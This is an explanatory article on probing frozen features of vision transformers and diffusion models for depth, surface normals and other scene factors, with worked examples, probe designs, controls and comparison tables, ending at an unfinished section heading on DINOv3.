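# Probing visual foundation models for depth, geometry, lighting and material

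## The scene behind an image, and the models studied

Visual foundation models are large vision models pretrained on broad collections of images and reused for many tasks. Most of them learn from images alone, or from images with captions. A photograph records a three-dimensional scene in two dimensions, and a line of research now looks inside these models for information about that scene. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) pose the starting question: how well do such models represent the 3D world behind their training images?

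A photograph shows a lamp on a table beside a wall. The lamp is off, and daylight enters from a window to the left, outside the frame. Every pixel records light that came through the window and bounced off a surface into the lens. The amount of light depends on several physical properties of the scene at once. These properties are called scene factors.

*Depth* is the distance from the camera to whatever a pixel shows, measured along that pixel's line of sight. It might be 2 metres for the lampshade and 2.5 for the wall behind it. The *surface normal* is the direction the surface faces at that pixel. On the tabletop it points straight up, on the wall it points horizontally into the room, and around the curved lampshade it turns steadily from one side to the other. *Viewpoint* is the camera's position and the direction it points. If the photographer steps to the right and shoots again, the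 lamp's switch lands on a different pixel. *Correspondence* is the pairing of pixels in two images that show the same 3D point, such as the switch.

The remaining factors concern light and material. *Albedo* is the share of light that a surface reflects, regardless of how strong the light is. *Shading* is the variation in brightness that comes from the angle between surface and light. The left side of the lampshade faces the window and looks bright, while the right side turns away and looks dark, although the fabric is the same all round. For a matte surface, brightness = albedo × shading. A *cast shadow* is a region that light doesn't reach because an object blocks it, like the lamp-shaped dark patch on the wall. *Material* is what a surface consists of, such as wood, glass, fabric or metal. It limits albedo but doesn't fully determine it (painted wood can be any colour), and it also governs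 gloss. The highlight on a glossy brass lamp base moves across the surface as the camera moves, while the pattern on matte wallpaper stays in place.

*A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts such properties by what they depend on. Planes and materials depend on the scene itself, shadows on its lighting, and depth and occlusion (one object hiding part of another) on the viewpoint. These factors are still connected. Moving the lamp 20 centimetres towards the wall increases its depth, shrinks its outline slightly and shifts its shadow, but does not change the albedo of the shade.

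### What one image leaves open

A camera flattens all this. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a 40-centimetre lamp at 2 metres has the same outline as a 20-centimetre lamp at 1 metre. A one-tenth scale model of the entire room, seen from a tenth of the distance, would also produce the same outlines. Focal length adds to the ambiguity, since doubling it doubles the size of everything in the picture.

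The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates metric depth from relative depth. Metric depth is given in metres. Relative depth is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. When both are unknown, if D is a valid depth map, then so is αD + β for any positive α and any β. Relative depth therefore shows which points are nearer, but not how many metres away they are.

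Brightness is ambiguous in the same way. A wall pixel with brightness 0.4 may show white paint (albedo 0.8) under shading of 0.5, or grey paint (albedo 0.5) under shading of 0.8. The dark patch beside the lamp may be a shadow or a stain.

A person or program judging depth from one photograph therefore relies on depth cues, patterns in the image that correlate with distance. Table lamps tend to be about the same size, so a small outline suggests a distant lamp. Floors and tabletops recede upwards in the picture, so things higher in the frame are usually farther away. Liu and colleagues recount that earlier methods built in cues such as shading, perspective, occlusion and defocus by hand, under restrictive assumptions, while modern methods learn them statistically from large datasets. Either way, a cue is only a regularity of ordinary photographs and can fail in an unusual one.

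### Tokens and layers

Most of the models in this literature are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts the image into small squares, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each square into a vector called a token. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, of which the lampshade might fill a dozen. The network adds to each token a second vector that marks the position of its square, and it puts one extra token, the class token, at the front to gather a summary of the whole image. The position vectors start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout and acquire it during training. In a trained model, each token therefore carries its place in the frame from the first layer on, which matters when probing for depth because height in the frame is a depth cue.

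The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. The original design has 12 layers in its Base size, 24 in Large and 32 in Huge. Each layer has an attention stage, in which every token takes in a weighted mix of information from the other tokens, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. Both stages add their result to the existing token rather than replacing it. A token for a patch of lampshade therefore starts as a description of 256 pixels and, several layers later, may also contain information about the table, the wall and the direction of the light.

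Researchers record these internal activations, called frozen features, from a pretrained model without changing its weights. They then train a small predictor, called a probe, on the features to predict a property such as depth. Because the tokens change from layer to layer, each result is specific to the layer the features came from.

### The model families and their training goals

Self-distillation trains a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) gives a student network and a teacher network different crops of one image and trains the student to match the teacher's output. A second objective hides some patches from the student only and trains it to match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and neither network gets captions or labels.

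*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this recipe from 1.1 billion parameters to 6.7 billion, with a core training set of about 1.7 billion images. In long training runs, the similarities between patch tokens became noisy, and unrelated parts of an image ended up with similar tokens. To fix this, the paper introduced Gram anchoring, which computes the similarity between every pair of patches in an image and keeps these similarities close to those from an earlier checkpoint, while still letting the individual tokens change.

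DINOv2 learned from images alone, but Oquab and colleagues drew about three million of its 142 million training images from the web because they resembled photographs in three depth benchmarks: NYU Depth V2, KITTI and SUN RGB-D. They left out the depth maps and removed near-duplicates of the benchmarks' test images, but the training set is still rich in the kinds of rooms and streets on which researchers later test the model. Depth measurements never entered DINOv3's self-supervised training, but they did influence its design. Siméoni and colleagues cite a lower depth-estimation error among their reasons for one change to the architecture.

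Masked reconstruction is a simpler goal. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides a random 75% of an image's patches, runs the encoder on the rest, and uses a small decoder to predict the missing pixels. It hides so many because a network could fill in a few missing patches by extending lines and textures from neighbouring ones. After training, the developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

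Some models learn by matching images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which instead classifies each pairing separately as true or false. A caption such as "a lamp on a table" leaves out how far away the lamp is and which direction the window is in, and Oquab and colleagues argue that this kind of supervision limits what the features retain.

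The families have begun to merge, which makes them harder to compare. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the matching objective and adds captioning and the prediction of box coordinates for described regions. For the last fifth of training, it also adds self-distillation and masked prediction. Models with different training goals also learn from different data. Among the ten models that El Banani and colleagues compare, MAE learned from the 1.3 million images in ImageNet-1k, while DINOv2 learned from 142 million. They chose public models of similar size where they could, but a gap between two models may owe as much to the data as to the goal. Their list also includes MiDaS, a model trained directly on depth maps, as a point of reference.

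### Diffusion models and noise steps

Text-to-image diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes latent diffusion, the basis of Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder first compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. In a common setting, 256 by 256 pixels in three colours become a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. Training mixes random noise into the latent, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a clean latent remains, which the autoencoder turns back into pixels.

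Stable Diffusion's original network is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional design that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Each layer has a grid of feature vectors in place of a vision transformer's tokens, and the caption enters through attention from grid cells to words. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer whose tokens are small patches of the latent. Their models took class labels such as "table lamp" as input. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, extended the idea to full captions by placing text and image tokens in one sequence, so that information flows both ways. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, another widely used generator, have this design, according to *ConceptAttention* (2025). *Generative Models* (2026), a survey,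 describes nearly all modern large image and video generators as working on latents.

The noise step is a setting that recognition models lack. Peebles and Xie compute the noisy latent at a given step as √a · z + √(1 − a) · ε, where z is the clean latent, ε is random noise, and a falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the thousandth. With their schedule, a is about 0.08 at step 500, so the image has a weight of 0.28 and the noise 0.96. Esser and colleagues use a straight path from image to noise, (1 − t) · z + t · ε, which gives the two equal weight at the halfway point. The halfway point is therefore much noisier in Peebles and Xie's formulation.

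To get features for a real photograph, Zhan and colleagues encode it, add the noise for a chosen step, run the network once and record the activations at a chosen layer. Each combination of step and layer gives a different set of features. A generation run starts without a photograph, and the scene takes shape over the steps, from the noisiest to the cleanest. A researcher who wants to alter the activations during generation therefore has to decide when as well as where to alter them.

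### Depth, or patterns that go with depth

Apart from reference models like MiDaS, none of these models is trained to predict depth. There is still some reason to expect them to learn it, since filling in a hidden stretch of wall, or removing noise from it, should be easier for a network that represents where the lamp stands and where the light comes from. But familiar textures and layouts might be enough for these tasks, and El Banani and colleagues see no clear reason why self-distillation should encourage a model to represent surfaces.

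Does a model trained without depth maps represent depth as a variable of the scene, or only patterns that correlate with depth? Suppose a probe reads the correct distance for a lamp, and the lamp is then moved onto a stack of books. It now sits higher in the frame, but its distance has barely changed. An internal quantity that tracks depth should stay nearly constant, while one that tracks height in the frame will drift. Any model must rely on cues, because a single image offers nothing else. To represent depth, it must combine them into a quantity that follows distance even when the cues disagree.

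The second half of the question is whether the model uses what it represents. If a generator represents the lamp's depth as a variable, editing that variable to bring the lamp closer should make the lamp larger and cover more of the wall, without changing the albedo of the shade. A *scene variable* is an internal quantity that tracks one scene factor while others change and that, when edited, has the same effects as a change in that factor. A probe can succeed on a feature that meets neither condition.

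The answer matters especially to researchers in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the causes behind raw data such as pixels. In theory, observations alone generally don't determine the causes, just as one photograph doesn't determine the lamp's size, so these researchers' methods also rely on known interventions, assumptions about how the data arise, or other additions. Large-scale pretraining was not designed to meet those conditions. If it yields scene variables anyway, then broad data and generic training goals provide more than the theory would suggest, and purpose-built methods are less necessary than they look. If it yields only correlated features, the case for those methods stands. Photographs are also an unusually fair test because the causes are already known from optics, whereas in many other domains researchers would first have to agree on what the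 causes are.

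## How a probe reads a scene property from frozen features

Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the features, date back to Alain and Bengio in 2016. Researchers soon used them to look for linguistic properties in language models. Later work, including *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), applies them to continuous geometric quantities such as depth.

El Banani and colleagues freeze the network's weights because retraining the whole network on depth maps would make a good result hard to interpret. The network might already have represented depth before retraining, or its weights might only have been a good starting point for learning it.

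### One experiment, from images to score

The experiment in *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) uses a ViT-B/16, a Base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The model was trained to classify images, without any depth maps.

NYU Depth V2 pairs photographs of indoor scenes with distances measured by a Kinect depth camera. Sanghavi uses 675 of its images for training, 120 for validation and 654 for testing. The label for each patch is the mean depth of its pixels divided by 10 metres, so a patch of wall 2.5 metres away gets the label 0.25.

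Next, Sanghavi runs every image through the frozen model and saves the tokens at 13 points: before the first layer (the input embedding) and after each of the 12 layers. Each image yields 196 tokens of 768 numbers at each point. A separate probe for each point then learns to predict a patch's depth from its token. Training stops when the error on the validation images hasn't improved for ten passes.

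The layer is also a choice, which should be made using validation images. With 13 layers to choose from, one may do well on the test images by luck, and choosing it for that reason would inflate the reported accuracy. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) compare four layers of each model on validation images, keep the best, train a probe on it five times from different random starts and report the average test score.

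Probing a diffusion model requires choosing a noise step as well as a layer. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained a depth probe for each of 16 attention layers of Stable Diffusion at each of 15 denoising steps, for a total of 240 probes. El Banani and colleagues instead fixed the noise at the first step, after finding that low noise worked best.

If photographs of the same room appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can also score well by recognising the room. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026), which studies whether models encode the direction from which a camera views two objects, therefore keeps all views of a scene in the same split.

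Papers report a probe's score in several ways. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the predicted and true values. Root-mean-square error gives large differences more weight. The accuracy δ₁ is the share of pixels whose predicted and true depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25, so for a lampshade 2 metres away, any prediction between 1.6 and 2.5 metres counts as correct. R² is the share of the variance in the true values that the probe explains. It is zero if the probe does no better than always predicting the mean, and negative if it does worse.

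### From a weighted sum to a dense probe

A linear depth probe multiplies each number in the token h by a weight and adds the results:

d̂ = w · h + b

For the ViT-B/16, the probe has 768 weights and one offset b. Sanghavi fits them by minimising the average of (d̂ − d)² over the training patches, where d̂ is the predicted depth and d is the true depth. The weights define a direction in feature space, and the predicted depth depends only on how far the token lies along that direction.

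Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg apply the same idea to a grid of activations. At layer l and denoising step t, their probe computes

D̂ = Interp(W · ε(l,t))

Here W turns the feature vector in each cell into one depth value, and Interp enlarges the resulting map to 512 by 512 pixels. W is fitted with the Huber loss. For an error of size r, this loss is r²/2 up to a threshold δ and δ(r − δ/2) beyond it, so a few badly wrong labels affect the fit less than under a squared loss.

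Even a linear probe involves tuning. Siméoni and colleagues normalise the features, then try six combinations of learning rate and weight decay for every model.

Some questions concern a region, such as whether the lamp is partly hidden. Danier and colleagues enlarge the feature map F to the size of the image and average it over the object's mask M, which is 1 inside the object and 0 outside:

f = Σ M(x) F(x) / Σ M(x)

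For questions about two regions, such as whether a dark patch on the wall is the lamp's shadow, the probe subtracts region B's average feature vector from region A's, f = f_A − f_B. It then passes f to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear step between two weighted sums.

Other properties belong to the whole image. The horizon line and the vanishing point, where parallel lines such as the two edges of a road appear to meet, may depend on patches that are far apart. Danier and colleagues use an attentive probe for these properties. Its attention stage learns a weight for each token, computes the weighted sum of the tokens and passes the result to a two-layer MLP. For most models, this probe predicted vanishing points much better than a plain MLP did.

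El Banani and colleagues use the largest probe of the group. Their dense multi-layer probe divides a vision transformer into four blocks, takes the features after each of the last three (layers 6, 9 and 12 in a Base-size model), and merges them through convolutions into a full map. It does not output a depth directly. For NYU it divides the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 equal bins, each about 4 centimetres wide, and assigns every pixel x a probability for each bin:

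p(x) = softmax(g(F₆, F₉, F₁₂))(x)

d̂(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · cₖ

Here g is the convolutional network, softmax turns its outputs into probabilities that sum to 1, and cₖ is the centre of bin k. One part of the loss compares depths but discounts any scale error shared by the whole image. Another compares how depth changes from pixel to pixel, which penalises blurred or misplaced edges. For surface normals, the same probe has four outputs per pixel instead of 256: three for the components of the direction and one for the estimated uncertainty.

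### How strong should a probe be?

El Banani and colleagues deliberately chose a strong probe. They argue that linear separability is a desirable and expected property of good features for object categories, but that it is unclear why a network should store 3D properties linearly, or all in one layer. For example, if a network stored the inverse of distance, 1/d, along some direction in its feature space, a linear probe for d would fit poorly even though no information was missing.

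The objection to strong probes is that they may compute the property themselves. A large enough network can predict depth from raw pixels, as depth estimators do. El Banani and colleagues tested one such estimator, a version of MiDaS that consists of a vision transformer with a decoder on top, and based their probe's design on that decoder. They describe the probe's capacity as relatively small, and the trends in their results settle after five passes through the data.

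In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether a probe's accuracy on language model features reflects the features or the probe's own ability to learn the task. Linear probes labeled words by part of speech about as well as MLPs did. But the MLPs were better at learning arbitrary labels, so their accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence that the features encode part of speech.

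The choice of probe affects models' depth scores more than it affects their ranking. Danier and colleagues ran a linear probe on the last layer of ten models that El Banani and colleagues had tested on NYU with the dense probe. The two sets of δ₁ scores have a rank correlation of 0.89. Nine models score about 5 to 15 percentage points higher with the dense probe. DINOv2, for example, rises from 87.8% to 93.4%. Nonlinearity can't explain the whole gain, since Danier and colleagues note that the dense probe also reads several layers, uses the class token for some models and has different training settings. SigLIP's score instead falls from 73.7% with the linear probe to 63.8% with the dense one. More capacity alone should not cause such a drop, so details of the set-up matter too.

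*MuM* (2025) introduces a model trained on multiple views of a scene and tests it with a linear probe for depth and a dense probe for surface normals. The model does better than MAE and worse than DINOv3 on both tasks.

In Sanghavi's experiment, a linear probe at layer 8 predicts depth with an average error of 0.875 metres, compared with 0.947 for an MLP with 257 times as many parameters. Sanghavi concludes that depth lies in a clean linear subspace and that the MLP's extra capacity fits noise. The MLP probably does fit noise, since it had only 675 training images. But its higher error doesn't show that the features hold no further nonlinear information about depth, because an MLP trained on more images might have found some.

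Linear and MLP probes disagree most clearly when the property is a relation between two things. For matching shadows to objects, a linear probe on DINOv2 features scores close to chance, while the MLP reaches 84%. Much of this gap probably comes from the input, which is the difference f between the two sets of features. If an object and its shadow have similar features, f is close to zero in every direction. A linear probe can only separate one side of a plane from the other, so it cannot pick out a small region around zero, whereas an MLP can.

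Camera motion is another such relation. In *SeeSE3*, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a camera had moved between two frames from the difference between the frames' features. A linear map failed, with an R² of −0.28 for DINOv2. When they passed each frame's features separately through a small MLP before subtracting, R² rose to about 0.65 on three indoor scenes. With raw pixels as input, R² stayed strongly negative even with the MLP, so the MLP was not computing the motion from scratch. But across 707 scenes from the same dataset, the DINOv2 version beat a constant guess in only 31%.

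A stronger probe does not always help. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), a linear readout of a physical quantity from DINOv3 became much less accurate for the most intense cases. An MLP and a small transformer showed the same decline.

A linear probe's success is therefore better evidence than a dense probe's of how a network arranges a property, because a weighted sum can compute very little on its own. Failure is weaker evidence because the features may contain the information in another form. It is good evidence that the information is absent only when stronger probes with enough training data also fail.

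### Controls, and what each one rules out

A linear probe may be accurate for reasons other than what the model learned. Researchers check for this by changing one part of the experiment and refitting the probe.

The most common control replaces the pretrained weights with random ones. The architecture, images, labels and probe stay the same, so any accuracy the probe still has did not come from pretraining. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg report a root-mean-square depth error of 0.47 for Stable Diffusion at the last denoising step and 0.95 for the same network with random weights. The gap shows that pretraining made depth easier to read from the network's features. But random layers may scramble information that was readable in the input, so the gap does not show that the trained network adds anything to that input.

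Probing the input embedding shows how much of a property was linearly readable before the network's later layers processed it. In Ding's probes for camera direction, the error can be as large as 180°, and random guessing gives an average of 90°. For the image generator PixArt-α, a linear probe has an error of 30.6° on the input embedding and 4.5° on one of the early layers, so the layers in between make the direction much easier to read. For MAE, the error on the input embedding is already 10.7°, so a good deal of the information was linearly available from the start. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg ran a similar check on the autoencoder that compresses Stable Diffusion's images. The depth error there was 0.84 even after the noise had gone, so the depth that their probe read came mainly from the denoising network.

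Pixel coordinates provide a simpler comparison. Region pooling uses an object's mask, which reveals where the object is. Danier and colleagues therefore replace the feature map with one that holds only each pixel's row and column. After pooling, the probe receives only the region's average position. If it still solves the task, the task was too easy. In one of their tests, the probe must use texture alone to determine which of two regions on a surface is nearer. The higher region would otherwise always be farther away, so they flip images at random.

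Ding extends the idea from coordinates to measurements. On familiar camera paths, an MLP that receives only the positions and sizes of the two objects and their shadows predicts the camera direction to within 3.6°, while the probe on PixArt-α's features predicts it to within 4.6°. The probe's accuracy on those paths is therefore not evidence that the model encodes more than a few simple image measurements.

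To test the procedure itself, the researcher shuffles the true labels across images and repeats the whole fit. A score well above chance points to overfitting or a leak between training and test data. Ding did this 100 times and got an average R² of 0.000, against 0.71 with the true labels. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses 1,000 shuffles and marks a probe's score only if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. A probe that reads height in the frame instead of depth would still pass this test easily.

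Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are more demanding. Full shuffling destroys all structure, while a control task keeps some and makes it meaningless. In their language experiments, every occurrence of a word gets the same randomly chosen label. "Lamp" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn this only by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the resulting measure:

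selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, and its 90% may come largely from memorisation.

Selectivity has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for a control task is a lookup table that only memorises and has no learned parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the features came from a random model. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the features as well as the probe, so selectivity does not isolate the probe's contribution.

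A depth probe needs a control for position in the frame, since position alone can help predict depth. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a language-model study, addresses a similar problem, in which a state's place in a chain of reasoning predicted the label. One of its controls shuffles the true labels only among states at the same place. For photographs, the equivalent would be to swap depth labels between images while keeping each label at its own patch position. This would preserve the average depth at every position but break the link between the labels and the particular room. A probe that beat this control would have to be using information about the particular scene.

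Controls of this kind can't correct poor labels. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used generated pictures, which have no measured depth, so they trained their probe to predict labels produced by the depth network MiDaS. If MiDaS places a lamp too far away because the lamp is high in the frame, the label is wrong, and a probe that relies on the same cue is scored as correct. The researchers also dropped about 10% of the images as visibly corrupted, partly because depth networks trained on natural photographs do poorly on them. They removed pictures without depth too, such as black-and-white comics, so the scores describe only the pictures that remained after both exclusions. The comparison with random weights still holds, since both networks were scored against the same labels, but the absolute accuracy is only as reliable as MiDaS's depth estimates.

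These controls also don't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) traces this objection through two 2021 papers and Belinkov's 2022 review of probing. Answering the objection requires intervening on the activations.

### How much of the depth reading did the model learn?

Sanghavi's experiment includes two of these controls, random weights and the input embedding. Converted to metres, the average errors on the test images are:

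| Features | Pretrained, linear | Pretrained, MLP | Random, linear | Random, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 1.127 | 1.110 | 1.195 | 1.123 |
| Layer 5 | 0.875 | 0.934 | 1.111 | 1.170 |
| Layer 8 | 0.875 | 0.947 | 1.122 | 1.233 |
| Layer 12 | 0.992 | 1.261 | 1.091 | 1.167 |

At layer 8, training the model lowers the linear probe's error from 1.122 to 0.875 metres, a reduction of 22%. The paper reports 23%, measured against a random baseline of about 1.07 metres, but 0.875 is only 18% below 1.07. Compared with the best random layer in the table, the reduction is 20%. By any of these figures, training helps, but the probe's error is not much higher on a network that has learned nothing.

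Sanghavi attributes the strong results with random weights to position. In indoor photographs, the floor usually fills the bottom of the frame and is close to the camera, while the far wall appears higher up. The random model adds a different position vector to each token, so the probe can use this pattern even though the model hasn't learned to recognize a floor. The position vectors are also random, but because there are only 196 of them in a 768-dimensional space, a weighted sum can give every position its own output. The probe can therefore learn the average depth at each position from the training images and predict that average for every new room.

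The pretrained model's input embedding supports this account. Its error is 1.127 metres, almost the same as the random model's at layer 8. In the input embedding, no token has received information from any other, so the probe can use only the patch's own pixels and its position. The pixels may contribute a little, for instance if ceilings tend to be pale. Sanghavi suggests replacing the position vectors with other kinds, or removing them, to see how much of this baseline error comes from position.

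Sanghavi attributes the remaining improvement to cues specific to each scene, such as the size of furniture and the orientation of surfaces. The improvement appears only after several layers of attention, which is consistent with this explanation. But a network trained to recognise objects might also lower the error by distinguishing carpet from ceiling, without estimating distance. The depth maps that El Banani and colleagues read from CLIP and MAE similarly seemed to reflect rough priors such as "floor pixels are close". The 22% measures everything training added that helps to predict depth, whether or not the model combines it into a quantity that varies with distance.

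## Depth and surface orientation

Sanghavi probed a single classifier. El Banani and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of pretraining let a probe recover depth, so they trained the same dense probe on the frozen features of many models. They covered 26 public checkpoints with ten training goals, and their main comparison uses one checkpoint per goal. Six of these ten are DINOv2, MAE, CLIP, SigLIP, Stable Diffusion and MiDaS. The other four are DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, which matches crops of an image; iBOT, which adds the prediction of hidden patches; DeiT III, an image classifier; and SAM, which outlines objects.

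### Ten models on rooms and objects

El Banani and colleagues used NYU Depth V2 for indoor scenes. They trained their depth probes on 24,231 images. Surface normals were available for only 1,449 images across the training and test sets combined, so the normal probes had far less training data.

For objects, they used NAVI, a set of photographs of 36 objects with a 3D model aligned to each photograph. They dropped two objects, trained the probes on series of views of the other 34, and tested them on photographs of the same objects in other poses and places. They also rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 at its nearest pixel to 1 at its farthest. Without this step, the probes learned an object's average distance but not its shape.

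A simple loss for normals penalises the angle between the predicted and true directions. It heavily penalises errors at pixels where the direction is ambiguous, such as the edge of a lampshade. El Banani and colleagues chose a loss that lets the probe predict its uncertainty at each pixel. High uncertainty reduces the weight of that pixel's error but adds a penalty of its own, so the probe can't reduce its loss by predicting high uncertainty everywhere.

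The table gives their 2024 results as percentages of pixels predicted correctly. A depth counts as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth (δ₁), and a normal counts as correct if it is within 11.25° of the true direction.

| Model | Training goal | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Normals, rooms | Normals, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation, hidden patches | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
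| DeiT III | Classification | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| iBOT | Self-distillation, hidden patches | 83.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 40.7 |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generation | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| DINO | Self-distillation | 80.4 | 56.6 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| MiDaS | Depth maps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| SAM | Object outlines | 75.6 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 36.7 |
| MAE | Hidden pixels | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 30.3 |
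| SigLIP | Captions | 63.8 | 36.5 | 30.7 | 21.5 |
| CLIP | Captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

DINOv2 scores best on every depth and surface-normal measure. Its root-mean-square depth error in rooms is 0.33 metres, against 0.95 for CLIP. El Banani and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion as a close second, but that is because of its surface normals, which rank second for rooms and third for objects. Its depth estimates rank fourth for rooms and sixth for objects.

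MiDaS ranks sixth on room depth, which is surprising for a model trained on depth maps. Scale may be part of the reason, because its training loss did not depend on the overall scale of a scene, whereas the room probe had to predict depth in metres. On objects, where rescaling removes absolute distance, MiDaS rises to third. DINOv2 also beats it there, by ten points, despite having a smaller network.

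### Why objects are the harder test

A probe can do fairly well on rooms without using information about shape. El Banani and colleagues suspected that the weaker models' probes relied on rough rules for normals, such as "floor pixels point up", as well as for depth. Fewer such rules apply to objects. A lamp may stand, lie on its side or hang from someone's hand, so identifying a pixel as part of a lampshade isn't enough to predict which way the surface faces.

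CLIP's normal maps are blurry but roughly right for rooms, and plainly wrong for objects. Its score falls from 28.9% on rooms to 17.0% on objects, a loss of about two-fifths, while DINOv2's falls by less than a quarter. So DINOv2's features contain a good deal of information about the surface in view, while much of what the probe predicts from CLIP's features is the layout of a typical room.

The object test also has weaknesses. The training and test photographs show the same 34 objects, so a probe could in principle recognise a toy car and output the shape it learned in training, much as a probe can recognise a room. The depth and normal tables also don't include a random network or a probe that sees only pixel positions. Sanghavi's results suggest that such a baseline would score well above zero on rooms. One entry in El Banani and colleagues' full results looks like a failed fit. The Base-size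 iBOT model trained on the larger ImageNet-22k gets 22.8% of object normals right, against 40.7% for the version trained on ImageNet-1k, although it is the better of the two on room normals. Differences of a few points in the object normals column are therefore weak evidence.

### Depth errors and normal errors

Models that do well on depth mostly do well on normals. For the ten models in the table, the rank correlation between the two room columns is 0.72. DeiT III causes most of the disagreement because it ranks second on depth and eighth on normals. Without it, the correlation is 0.97. El Banani and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that both tasks measure one underlying ability.

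Within a single model, depth errors and surface normal errors only partly coincide. For DINOv2 on NYU, the correlation between them is 0.37 when errors are averaged over each image, but only 0.13 pixel by pixel. Squaring these correlations gives the variance the two kinds of error share, about 14% and 2%. An image with large depth errors is somewhat more likely to have large normal errors, but they mostly occur at different pixels.

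El Banani and colleagues explain this by arguing that depth and orientation depend on different image cues, so their predictions fail in different places. Another explanation is that a surface normal depends on how depth changes from one pixel to the next, not on the depth itself. If a probe places a wall at 3 metres when it is really at 2.5, every depth on the wall is 20% too large, but the wall still faces the right way. If the predicted wall instead has a false ripple that rises 2 centimetres over a width of 5 centimetres, the depth is off by less than 1%, but the surface tilts by 22°. Both kinds of mistake would weaken the correlation even if a model stored one consistent surface and both probes read from it.

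So the 0.13 figure does not show that DINOv2 stores depth and orientation separately. The agreement across models also does not show that any of them stores a surface, since features that are cleaner overall would raise both scores. A more direct test would compute normals from a model's predicted depth map and compare them with the normals predicted by the orientation probe.

### Right order, wrong distance

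CLIP's poor depth scores seem to contradict a result from Zhan and colleagues, who tested whether a probe can tell which of two regions in a photograph is farther away. CLIP scored an AUC of 99.2. AUC is the percentage chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50. Yet when Danier and colleagues fitted a linear probe to CLIP's last layer, its predictions came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for only 43.8% of NYU pixels, compared with 87.8% for DINOv2.

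The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Take a room with five things in it, and a probe whose predictions bunch around the average distance of 3 metres:

| | True depth (m) | Predicted depth (m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 2.2 | 2.20 |
| Table | 2 | 2.6 | 1.30 |
| Sofa | 3 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Bookcase | 4 | 3.4 | 1.18 |
| Far wall | 5 | 3.8 | 1.32 |

The probe puts all ten pairs in the right order, but only its predictions for the sofa and the bookcase are within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so its δ₁ is 40%, not far from CLIP's. The predictions follow the rule 1.8 + 0.4d, which is typical of a regression on features that carry little information about distance, because staying close to the average keeps the error down. Multiplying every true depth by 1.3 would be an even simpler failure, with a perfect order and a δ₁ of zero.

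The ordering task is easier in other ways too. A region covers many tokens, and averaging over them cancels errors that would count fully in a pixel-by-pixel score. Zhan and colleagues also searched for the best layer, while the 43.8% comes from the last one. The choice of layer can't explain most of the gap, though, because the dense probe uses three layers of CLIP and still gets only 52.1%.

CLIP's ability to order points by depth also has limits. Danier and colleagues fitted linear probes for Depth in the Wild, a dataset in which people judged which of two points in a photograph is closer. The CLIP probe's predictions differed from these judgments 35% of the time, compared with 12% for the DINOv2 probe. CLIP's features contain a coarse near-to-far layout, which is enough to order two well-separated regions but often not two arbitrary points.

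### DINOv3 and the other newer encoders

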